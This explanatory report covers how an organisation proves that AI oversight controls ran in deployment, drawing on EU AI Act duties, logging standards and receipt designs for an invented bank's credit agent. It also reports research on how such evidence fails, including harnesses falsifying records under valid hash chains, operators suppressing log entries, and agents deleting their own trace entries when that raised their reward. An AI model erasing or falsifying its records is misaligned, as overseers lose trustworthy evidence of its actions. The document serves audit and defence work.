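# Proving to regulators that required AI oversight controls ran in deployment

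## What has to be proved, and against whose possible error or deceit

Runtime evidence of AI oversight is the set of records an organisation uses to show that required safeguards, usually called controls, operated while an AI system was in use. Controls include log entries, automatic checks against policy and reviews by a person. Some laws now require them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires automatic logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, and those duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The regulator or auditor who judges compliance normally did not see the system act and has only the evidence the organisation can produce.

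Much of what organisations produce, such as policies and governance charts, shows that somebody planned a safeguard but not that it ran on a particular person's loan application. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas imagines a firm that uses an AI tool to rank customer complaints, some of them about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm hands over an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final routing, so the reviewer can only infer what happened.

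Configuration files are closer to the deployed system but have the same limit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's configuration includes an approval step. An auditor can learn from it what the agent was able to do in March, but not whether anyone approved the March emails, because a configuration doesn't record emails.

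Ordinary logs of inputs and outputs also fail to prove that a control ran. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, describes a stored prompt and answer as a transcript. It shows that a user asked and the system answered, but not whether a policy check ran or was bypassed.

### The example and the basic terms

From here on, this report uses the example of a bank that lets an AI agent decide consumer credit applications. The bank and its figures are invented. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts through other software. This one reads an application, fetches a credit report, and approves, declines or refers the case. It handles 41,200 applications a month. Every decision must pass a policy check before it takes effect, and 5,000 cases a month go to 12 human reviewers, or about 417 cases each. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and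 Vishnu, 2026) describes real agents of this general kind, which verify applicants for a US consumer credit product and send roughly one case in five to a person.

The provider is the software company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the bank, which uses the agent under its own authority. In this case, the deployer must show that its controls ran. A relevant action is any action by the agent that a required control applies to, such as declining a loan.

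The control acts at an enforcement point, a component that an action must pass through and that can allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. Guda and colleagues used the layer through which their agents called other programs as the enforcement point. The enforcement point works alongside a log, a file or database to which software adds an entry for each event.

Hashes and digital signatures protect such entries. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. If each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a hash chain. When someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature for a piece of data, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature ties the data to the key but doesn't show that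 the data are true.

A receipt is a signed record that a named control ran on a named action, with its version, time and result. Designs differ in what else they include. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the requesting agent signs the receipt and the enforcement service then signs over the agent's signature, so that a later change to either part can be detected. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) adds a sequence number and a marker showing whether the record had reached permanent storage before the system replied.

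The word "attestation" has two meanings in this field. Auditors often use it for a person's signed statement, such as a manager's declaration that the policy check operated all year. Security engineers use it for a machine's signed report, such as a processor's record of which software it loaded. The declaration depends on the manager's knowledge and honesty, while the processor's report depends on the hardware's design and on how well its keys are protected.

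### Five claims in one sentence

What the bank wants to prove fits in one sentence: the required control ran on every relevant action. That sentence contains five claims.

1. Every relevant action has a record.
2. Nobody has changed a record.
3. The approved version of the check ran.
4. The result of the check governed the action that followed.
5. Any human reviewer could exercise judgement, and did.

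Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

The first possible source of error is the records. Suppose the policy check works perfectly all month, but the logging software silently drops 300 entries. The bank checked 41,200 applications but can show records for only 40,900. Nobody tampered with the log, and it looks intact because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in a hash chain (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). A chain that has lost its newest entries also still verifies (*No Decision Without a Record*, 2026). The auditor can't distinguish a checked decision whose entry was lost from a decision that bypassed the check, because neither appears in the log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that such a log is no evidence of completeness, which means that every relevant action has a record.

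This happens in unmodified software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines agent harnesses, the programs that drive a model, carry out its requests and record what happened. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one request per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 were missing requests the model had made, yet all 19 appeared complete and orderly.

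Changed records are the more familiar worry. For example, after an applicant complains about a decline, an employee might lower the income recorded on the file so that the decline looks justified. The action still has its record, the right check ran and took effect, and the reviewers did their work. Hash chains and signatures are meant to detect this kind of change, but they protect an entry only once it has been written. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced, yet the chain verified in all 28.

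A deployment described by Guda and colleagues shows how an agent can run the wrong version of a check. The compliance team removed a rule that had required extra identity checks for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but no person had yet signed off on its release to the live system, so the agent kept applying the old rule to customers who no longer fell under it. Internal audit found the error, which the agent's own monitoring had missed. A log could have accurately recorded each decision made under the old rule. The case also shows that "approved" is ambiguous unless someone specifies whose approval counts, since the compliance team had retired the old rule but it was still current under the release procedure.

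A receipt that names the approved version while other code runs is a worse failure. A signature can't rule this out because, as Beshane writes, it proves that a trusted key signed a statement but not that the policy code executed correctly. Evidence on that point has to come from another source, such as hardware that reports what it loaded.

A correct check may also have no effect. Say the check returns "refer to a person" and the agent, through a programming fault, sends the applicant a decline anyway. The log holds intact records of both the check and the decline. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) lists an action that takes effect after a denial as a separate threat. For the same reason, *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for the decision, the delivery of the instruction, the execution and the observed effect, and forbids inferring any of them from the one before.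 It compares the hash of the action that the check authorised with the hash of the action that the system reports having executed. If the check passed a loan of 5,000 and the agent issued 15,000, the hashes differ. If they match, the auditor knows that the two records agree, but not that the payment happened as recorded.

Human review can fail even when its records are complete and unaltered. A reviewer who presses "agree" on all 417 files without opening one still leaves 417 such records, each of a decision that took effect. Zhao observes that a confirmation logged by an interface shows an event under someone's account, and that even a formal approval does not show what the person understood. The word "could" in the fifth claim matters as much as "did", because even a careful reviewer cannot judge without access to the applicant's documents and the power to overturn the agent's decision.

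In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar separation by another route. They divide an agent's auditability into five dimensions, including whether an auditor can tell from the record if a policy was followed and whether responsibility can be traced, and argue that each can fail while the others hold. They also say that the other dimensions depend on the integrity of the record, which applies to the bank too. Any of the bank's five claims could be false while the others are true, but most of the evidence for them is in the same log. An auditor who cannot rule out changes to that log cannot rely on it to show which version of the check ran or what the reviewer did.

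A claim about every action is harder to prove than to disprove. Zhao's scheme gives a claim about all actions in a period one of three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if even one authenticated decision broke the policy, whatever the state of the bank's other 41,199 files. It is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter. If the log of checks for one afternoon is missing, the bank must answer for a record-keeping failure, but the auditor cannot conclude that the afternoon's decisions went unchecked.

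### Whom the evidence must withstand

A record's value as evidence depends on who might have damaged it. The mildest case is an operator who loses evidence through carelessness. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when several processes wrote to one ledger at once, 9.66% of records disappeared silently with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Operators can also lose evidence by choosing speed over safe storage. Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it replied before the disk had confirmed the record, and about 242 when it waited, but a crash at the wrong moment could erase the evidence in the faster mode. The invented bank decides roughly one application a minute, so it would gain almost nothing from the faster mode.

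A dishonest employee acts on purpose but controls only part of the system. The employee may be a reviewer who approves files unread, or a database administrator who edits an entry. Cryptographic protection is most effective against the administrator, provided someone else holds the keys. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that, for its own audit log, a plain hash chain exposes accidents and tampering by people without special privileges, while a chain computed with a secret key also exposes tampering by someone who can write to the log but does not have the key. That protection fails if the administrator and the keyholder collude.

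Suppliers can undermine the bank's evidence without touching its systems. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines a deployer that uses a model through a vendor's service and has no access to the model's weights or internal traces. The vendor may also update the model it serves. The bank could therefore hold a record, made in good faith, that names a model the vendor had since replaced.

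The agent also belongs on the list of parties whose error or deceit is possible, since it often helps produce its own record. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and also without being asked when deletion raised their reward.

Companies that sell compliance evidence are suppliers as well. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance automation start-up, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used schemes for assessing information security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the allegations include sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Delve denied generating the reports, according to Development Corporate. The accusation remains unproven, but IANS notes that if such certifications are flawed, the liability may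 fall on the companies that relied on them.

The deployer, here the bank, is the hardest party to guard against. It owns the machines that run the check, the keys that sign the receipts and the storage that holds the log, and a bad finding would hurt it. It can replace the code, make the log record whatever it chooses, and sign the result with a valid key. It can also change an entry later by rewriting the log from that point and recomputing the chain. Many technical designs leave this case out. Beshane states that the prototype does not defend against an administrator who replaces code, keys, logs and the verifier's settings together.

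Zhao gives a short proof that no way of analysing the bank's own log can make up for this. The argument can be illustrated with two versions of the same month, in which the log holds the same 41,200 entries, each with a passed check. In one version, the log is complete. In the other, the agent also declined one more applicant without a check, and the bank left that decline out. An auditor who reads only the bank's log sees identical files and must reach the same verdict both times. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the bank hid a decline and "contradicted" would be wrong if the log was complete. Signatures do not help, because the omission alters no signed entry. The proof holds even on the generous assumption that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

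The solution is to have someone other than the party being checked keep a record. Dai and colleagues looked at sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then kept a second ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between harness and model, and checked each record against the other. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. The researchers controlled the second ledger in that experiment. If a bank ran both the agent and the ledger, the comparison would catch a faulty harness but not a bank determined to deceive, because the bank would control both records.

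Some proposals therefore make independence a formal requirement. OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), an open standard for evidence that AI controls executed, requires the attesting party to be structurally independent of the party it attests about, and treats self-attestation as non-compliant. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, periodically anchors its log with an outside party so that later tampering can be detected. According to its threat model, the operator can still suppress entries before the next anchor, and the proposed remedy is shorter intervals or a second signature.

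## Turning the legal duties into claims that can be checked

An auditor has to translate each duty in the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) into a claim that records can confirm or refute. For example, the bank must assign oversight of the agent to people with "the necessary competence". Logs don't record competence, but an auditor can check whether each of the 12 reviewers finished the provider's training before deciding their first case. For each duty, the auditor has to establish who owes it, which fact would show compliance, and what the article leaves open.

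### When the duties begin

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk: those with uses listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person qualifies for credit, and those in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for both groups, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the reason was that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

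Accounts differ on when the EU adopted this regulation, probably because several dates could qualify. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, dates the regulation 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The postponement covers the articles on logging, human oversight and log retention, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The rules on incident reports and monitoring after sale are in another chapter, which kept its earlier date, but they concern high-risk systems and have little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

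If a system was on the market or in service before the duties began, its operators are exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Suppose the bank put its agent into service in March 2027 and relies on this exemption. It then has to show that nobody has significantly changed the design since 2 December 2027, which requires much the same version records as a bank without the exemption needs. An agent built on a model that its supplier updates every few months may not stay exempt for long.

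### Recording events and keeping the log

Article 12 applies to the provider, here the software company. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: recognising when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

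This is a duty to build in the ability to log. An auditor can test it by sending the agent trial applications and checking for the log entries. The test shows that the agent can log, but not that logging was switched on in March or that it captured all 41,200 applications.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For credit decisions, the provider must work out which events are relevant, and the Act doesn't expressly require an entry for every declined application.

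Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are "under their control". Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule.

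The words about control leave a gap, because neither article obliges the bank to gain control of a log it lacks. If the agent runs in the software company's cloud, the bank may receive only the decisions while the company holds the detailed log. If the company rents its language model from a third firm, that firm may hold another part of the log, and it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the credit system. Article 25 helps a little, because it requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but the bank is not a party to that agreement. Before it buys the agent, the bank should list who holds each part of the log and secure access by contract to the parts it will not hold.

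Six months may also be too short. Suppose the bank declines an applicant on 10 January 2028 and deletes the log entry on 11 July. The bank had to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system, and in September the applicant asks why it refused the loan. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises Article 86 as giving people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The bank met the six-month minimum, but it would struggle to argue that this period was appropriate for a system that decides on credit. The Act also requires financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already demands, so banking rules may determine how long the bank must keep them.

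### Whether an outsider must be able to verify the log

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a log that an outsider can verify. They do not mention hash chains, signatures or independent copies, and they do not oblige anyone to compare the number of entries with the number of actions. On a literal reading, a text file that the bank's own administrator can edit would satisfy them. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not protect against tampering by the deployer.

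A regulator could argue that the purpose of Article 12 fills the gap. Logging must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree appropriate to the system's purpose, and nobody can trace what a system did from a log that its owner is free to rewrite. But the article doesn't explicitly require logs to be protected from rewriting, and "appropriate" leaves room to accept less traceability. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could settle the point.

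The provider's instructions for use offer a more definite route. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must tell the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs properly. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions. If the software company's instructions require the bank to send each log entry to storage that another firm controls, the bank is legally required to do so.

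The AI Act doesn't mention an automatic check before each credit decision. The bank's policy check becomes a legally required control if the provider's instructions or lending rules prescribe it. An auditor should therefore begin with the edition of the instructions that was current on the date of the decision.

### Oversight by people

Article 14 mostly concerns design, so it too falls on the provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry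 out.

Article 26(2) requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An auditor can check dated training records, the permissions on each reviewer's account, and a list of the measures that the provider left to the bank, with proof that each was in place. To check authority, the auditor can look for cases in which a reviewer overruled the agent and the applicant received the reviewer's decision.

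Neither article requires a person to look at every case. The bank's reviewers see 5,000 applications a month, and Article 14 would allow the other 36,200 to pass without review as long as the oversight is commensurate with the risk. The Act also sets no limit on a reviewer's caseload and does not require a record of what the reviewer read.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Because the duty specifies a number, it is easy to turn into a claim that at least two different people confirmed each match before the deployer acted on it. A broad exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Where the rule applies, Article 12 requires the log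 to identify the people who verified the match, but not to show when each one confirmed it or whether the second had already seen the first one's answer. A deployer that wants to prove separate verification has to record those facts as well.

### Monitoring, incidents and access for authorities

Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions. Under the Act, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as meeting this duty. A supervisor would therefore look at the bank's ordinary governance records, such as risk reports and the decisions taken on them. This rule covers only monitoring, so the bank must still provide competent oversight and report promptly.

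Article 72 places a parallel duty on the provider, which must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale, including data from deployers. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The plan shows what the provider intended to monitor, but to show that monitoring took place, the provider also needs the data it received and a record of how it responded.

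If the bank has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, the bank must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the bank must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that made the agent decline people because of their ethnic origin could qualify. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority, normally no later than 15 days after the provider or the bank learns of the incident. If the bank can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the bank.

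Acknowledgements from the recipients can easily prove the order and timing of the notices, but it is harder to establish when the bank "identified" the incident. Suppose a monitoring program flagged the pattern of declines on 3 May and a manager first read the alert on 20 May. The Act does not specify which of those days counts. The bank should keep both times, because a record with only the later one would hide a delay of 17 days.

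Article 21 requires a provider, on a reasoned request from an authority, to hand over the documentation that demonstrates conformity and give access to the logs under its control. Article 26(12) gives the deployer a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 74, the authority for a bank that uses AI in its financial services is normally the national financial supervisor. Authorities can also obtain a system's source code if they need it to assess conformity and other ways of testing have proved insufficient, but the code doesn't show which version ran on a given day.

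The bank and its supplier may answer to different authorities. The European Union gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That power covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. If the software company built the agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank. AI Office inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and the Office can order a company to retain data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents in machine-readable form through the market surveillance authority, which may request them from the deployer. All these powers give access only to existing records, so an inspector cannot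 use them to recover events that were never logged.

### Fines

Eduverse lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties of providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. The higher amount applies to large companies, while the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms and now also to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". If the invented bank has an annual turnover of €2 billion, it faces up to €60 million for breaching Article 26 and up to €20 million for misinforming an authority.

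The fine for misinformation also covers incorrect or incomplete answers to an authority's request, so the bank has a financial reason to care about completeness. Suppose the supervisor asks for every decision made in March, and the bank sends a log that is missing 300 entries because its software dropped them. If the bank has counted its applications separately, it can disclose the shortfall when it sends the log, but otherwise it may present the log as the whole month in good faith.

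### The two logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act omits. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU cites a European standard in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on the technical side, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written for the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division follows a 1991 agreement under which the European body CEN works alongside international standards or builds on them, to avoid duplicate work.

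Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that neither standard was finished and that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. On 28 May 2026, CEN opened the enquiry on prEN 18229-1, a stage for comments from its national members. The planned publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Those dates would leave providers about six months before the Annex III duties begin, or less if publication is delayed.

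ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

- Operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring, which includes unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain and model drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs.
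- Human oversight, such as a manual intervention.

For the bank, an application would be a user request and the decline would be its outcome. These two triggers come closer than Article 12 does to requiring a record of every relevant action. But under the draft, organisations also choose which events to log according to risk, so a provider could still justify leaving some out.

The draft separates the information it requires in a log from the information it only recommends. It describes a typical entry as a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event (such as a reviewer's override), the data themselves and a level of severity. It has separate storage provisions for access by third parties, by the organisations that use the AI and by those that provide it. The technical documentation must cover retention, timestamp accuracy and how failures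 are handled, including what the system does when the log's memory is full. An auditor should ask early for the documentation on full memory, since it may show that the agent keeps deciding applications after logging has stopped.

In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, organisations "shall" identify their requirements for protecting the log's integrity, and entries "should" carry timestamps. Checking that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering is only something that logging "can" include. A provider could therefore follow those clauses and still supply a log whose completeness nobody has tested. However, the draft allows the logging component to sit outside the AI system, for example in a separate monitoring service, which would make an independent ledger easier to build.

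CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor can therefore pick a past decision and check whether the log alone shows which version of the system made it.

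The test compares the software with the version that the software company marketed, but the policy check may contain rules that the bank wrote itself. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues described, an agent kept applying a rule that the compliance team had withdrawn, and the software could have matched the marketed version throughout. The evidence of which version ran also has to come from the logs, so it is only as reliable as the program that wrote the version number into them.

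Under the draft, how much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider answers questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, and the answers add requirements. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, an applicant who loses a flat because the agent wrongly declined a loan can't get the flat back, and may learn of the error only a year later. If the provider classes that harm as irreversible, keeping logs for six months would not be enough.

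A note in the draft states that an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a missing policy check is an event that a provider may have to log. The check can't record its own absence, so another component has to detect that a result is missing. For example, a program could start a timer when an application arrives and write "no check result" if none follows within a minute. The draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which means a log with 300 missing entries lacks integrity even if every remaining hash is valid.

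The draft is mainly for providers, so most of it would affect the bank indirectly. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes that the draft covers the events deployers need for monitoring and the content of the instructions for use. Once a provider includes such content in the instructions, Article 26 obliges the bank to follow it.

### Record and oversight duties outside the AI Act

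The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. These rules matter for the 36,200 cases that no reviewer sees. The GDPR also requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to show that it complies with the data protection principles. The AI Act has no equally general requirement for deployers.

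In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. This is more than four times the AI Act's minimum retention period. The rule predates AI agents and applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. It does not require the lender to prove that a particular check ran.

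South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It classes loan screening as a "high-impact" use and requires the businesses responsible to provide for human supervision and keep documents on their safety measures. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so in late 2026 companies are bound by these duties but have little experience of enforcement.

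### The bank's duties as claims

The table covers the bank's duties under the AI Act and two provider duties that the bank's evidence depends on. The Act seldom specifies what proof is needed, so the last column lists evidence that would let an auditor decide whether each claim is true.

| Duty | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The provider builds automatic logging into the agent (Article 12) | Every application the agent decided in March has a log entry | A count of entries set against a separate count of applications and decision letters |
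| The provider makes human oversight possible (Article 14) | A reviewer could reverse any referred decision and stop the agent | Tests of the override and stop functions; cases in which a reversal changed the letter sent |
| The bank follows the instructions for use (Article 26(1)) | Each decision ran with the settings and checks that the instructions prescribe | The instructions current on that date; a version number in each record; separate evidence of which code ran |
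| The bank assigns competent overseers (Article 26(2)) | All 12 reviewers had training, authority and support when they decided | Dated training records; account permissions; caseloads; reversed decisions |
| The bank monitors the agent (Article 26(5)) | Staff applied the bank's governance rules to the agent and acted on warnings | Risk reports; alerts with the time and nature of the response |
| The bank reports risks and serious incidents (Articles 26(5) and 73) | It informed the right parties, in the right order and without delay | Times of the first alert and first human reading; acknowledgements from recipients |
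| The bank keeps the logs under its control (Article 26(6)) | It can produce any entry from the retention period as the system first wrote it | Retrieval of a random sample; proof that nobody changed it; contracts for logs held by suppliers |
| The bank informs applicants (Article 26(11)) | Every applicant received notice that the bank uses a high-risk system | Sent notices matched to application numbers |
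| The bank cooperates with authorities (Article 26(12)) | The records it handed over were correct and complete | An export with counts and hashes; a list of known gaps |

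## Deciding what each record must contain

A log can be complete and unaltered and still lack the fact an auditor needs. Suppose the bank's entry for one application reads "20931, decline, 14:03, permitted". The auditor can see that the agent declined the application and that some check permitted that decision, but not which policy applied or whether the agent had authority to decide. More entries of the same kind would not help. The bank therefore has to decide what each record must contain before it builds the log, starting from the questions it expects to answer.

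### Janssen's criterion

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for whether a record can answer a yes-or-no legal question about particular events. These questions are about whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. Janssen argues that the record must label the events with the legal category at issue (he calls this typing). It must also include the relation on which the answer depends, such as where data came from, who authorised an act, or whether a permission was still valid when someone used it.

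The test does not cover judgements about patterns of behaviour. Whether the agent treats older applicants unfairly depends on thousands of decisions taken together, so Janssen leaves out fairness, along with robustness, explainability and transparency.

He applies the test to four questions, starting each time from a bare log that shows what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it.

To show whether protected data left a controlled environment, a record needs a category for the data and another for the channel. A bare log can show that the bank's agent sent a file to some address at 14:02, but not that the file was an applicant's payslip or that the address belonged to an outside company.

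**Was a human able to intervene?** Suppose the agent declines an application at 14:03:05 and the letter goes out at 14:03:07. The log shows both events, but a human could have intervened only if someone had the authority to stop the letter and enough time to do it. The auditor needs to know who held that authority and when the chance to use it began and ended.

**Did an information barrier hold?** In Janssen's example, one agent can read a deal room (a store of confidential documents about a transaction), and another can send messages to a trading desk. The company permits each action on its own. A breach occurs only if information from the deal room reaches the desk, so the record must link the message to the documents behind it and mark which side of the barrier each belongs to. Even a record with these links misses some flows. An employee may read a document on one screen and retype it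 on another, or an agent may write a summary that is no longer linked to its sources.

**Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it?** Suppose a manager authorises the agent to decide loans of up to €10,000 until 31 March, then withdraws the permission on 20 March. If the agent declines a loan on 24 March, a log of that decision alone shows that the agent used the permission, but not that the manager had already withdrawn it. The auditor also needs a record of the permission, its limits, and when it was granted and withdrawn.

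The category does not have to be in the log entry itself, because Janssen accepts any functionally equivalent form. The bank could log only the address and keep a register of outside companies' addresses. The register then becomes part of the evidence, and the bank must keep old versions of it, since an address that is external today may have been internal in March.

Janssen presents the criterion only as a necessary condition. A record with both features can still be incomplete or false. If the bank labels every payslip "public data", a regulator can use the bank's log to answer the question about protected data, but the answer will be wrong.

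The two features are necessary almost by definition, because nobody can work out an answer from a record that lacks a fact the answer depends on. It is less clear that they are enough to make a question answerable. Janssen concludes that they are by reading "relation" broadly enough to include origin, authority and time, a step he himself rates as contestable. The criterion is most useful for finding missing fields before the bank starts logging.

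### A receipt for one declined loan

Janssen's *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (2026), a companion paper, lists five questions a supervisor would ask about an agent's action: who took it, on what authority, using what data, under which policy version, and with what human intervention. Janssen runs an AI governance consultancy and discloses an interest in the adoption of such specifications, but the five questions are still a reasonable starting point for the bank's receipts.

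Suppose that on 14 March 2028 the agent proposes to decline application 20931, a request for €8,000 over 48 months. The bank's policy permits a decline on grounds of affordability only if monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. This applicant earns €2,400 a month and pays €1,080 towards debts, or 45%, so the check allows the decline. The receipt could contain these fields:

| Field | Content in this case | What the bank cannot show without it |
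|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | Application 20931, decline, first attempt | That this decline has a record, because nobody can match the receipt to the application |
| Hash of the exact parameters | Hash of the full decline instruction | That the check governed this instruction and not a different one |
| Control and policy version | Affordability check, version 7.2, with a hash of its rules | That the approved version ran |
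| Inputs to the check | Hashes of the income and debt figures, with the figures in a separate store | That version 7.2 would give this result for this applicant |
| Result | "Allow decline", with a reason code | That the decline followed the check's result |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 14:03:05 | That the check came before the decline and used the policy in force |
| Authority | Credit agent 3, under a mandate valid until 31 March 2028 | That the agent was entitled to decide, or, in a referred case, which person did |
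| Link to the preceding record | Hash of the previous receipt | That nobody later removed or changed a record in the sequence |

The bank then signs the whole receipt. Several of these fields are easy to fill in badly.

The parameter hash can't identify an action if two different actions can produce the same hash. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that checks and records the actions of coding agents before they run. CATP converts each request to a common format and then hashes it. For one agent, OpenAI's Codex, the conversion joined the separate parts of a command with spaces. Zhou tried two commands, one with the single part "a b" and the other with the parts "a" and "b". They printed different text when run, but CATP gave them the same hash because the conversion had erased the difference before hashing. If the bank's software dropped the currency before hashing, a loan of 8,000 euros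 and a loan of 8,000 Polish zloty would have the same hash.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which hashes don't match although nobody changed the instruction. This can happen when two programs write the same instruction differently, one with the amount first and the other with the term first. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) prevents this by fixing the order of fields and the format of numbers before computing a hash.

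A policy's version number is weak evidence by itself, because someone can edit the rules without changing the number. The receipt in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore contains both the version number and a hash of the policy. The hash must also date from the time of the decision, so in Zhou's design the receipt copies it from the log entry that CATP wrote then. If the receipt took the hash from the current policy file, one issued in April could contain the hash of April's rules for a decision made in March.

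An auditor who has the inputs and the rules can run the check again. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) relies on this for deterministic policies, which always give the same result for the same inputs. Here the auditor enters €2,400 and €1,080 into version 7.2 and should get "allow decline". Any other result means the record is wrong or different code ran. A match does not show that the applicant earned €2,400. The method also fails if the check is a language model, which may answer differently the second time.

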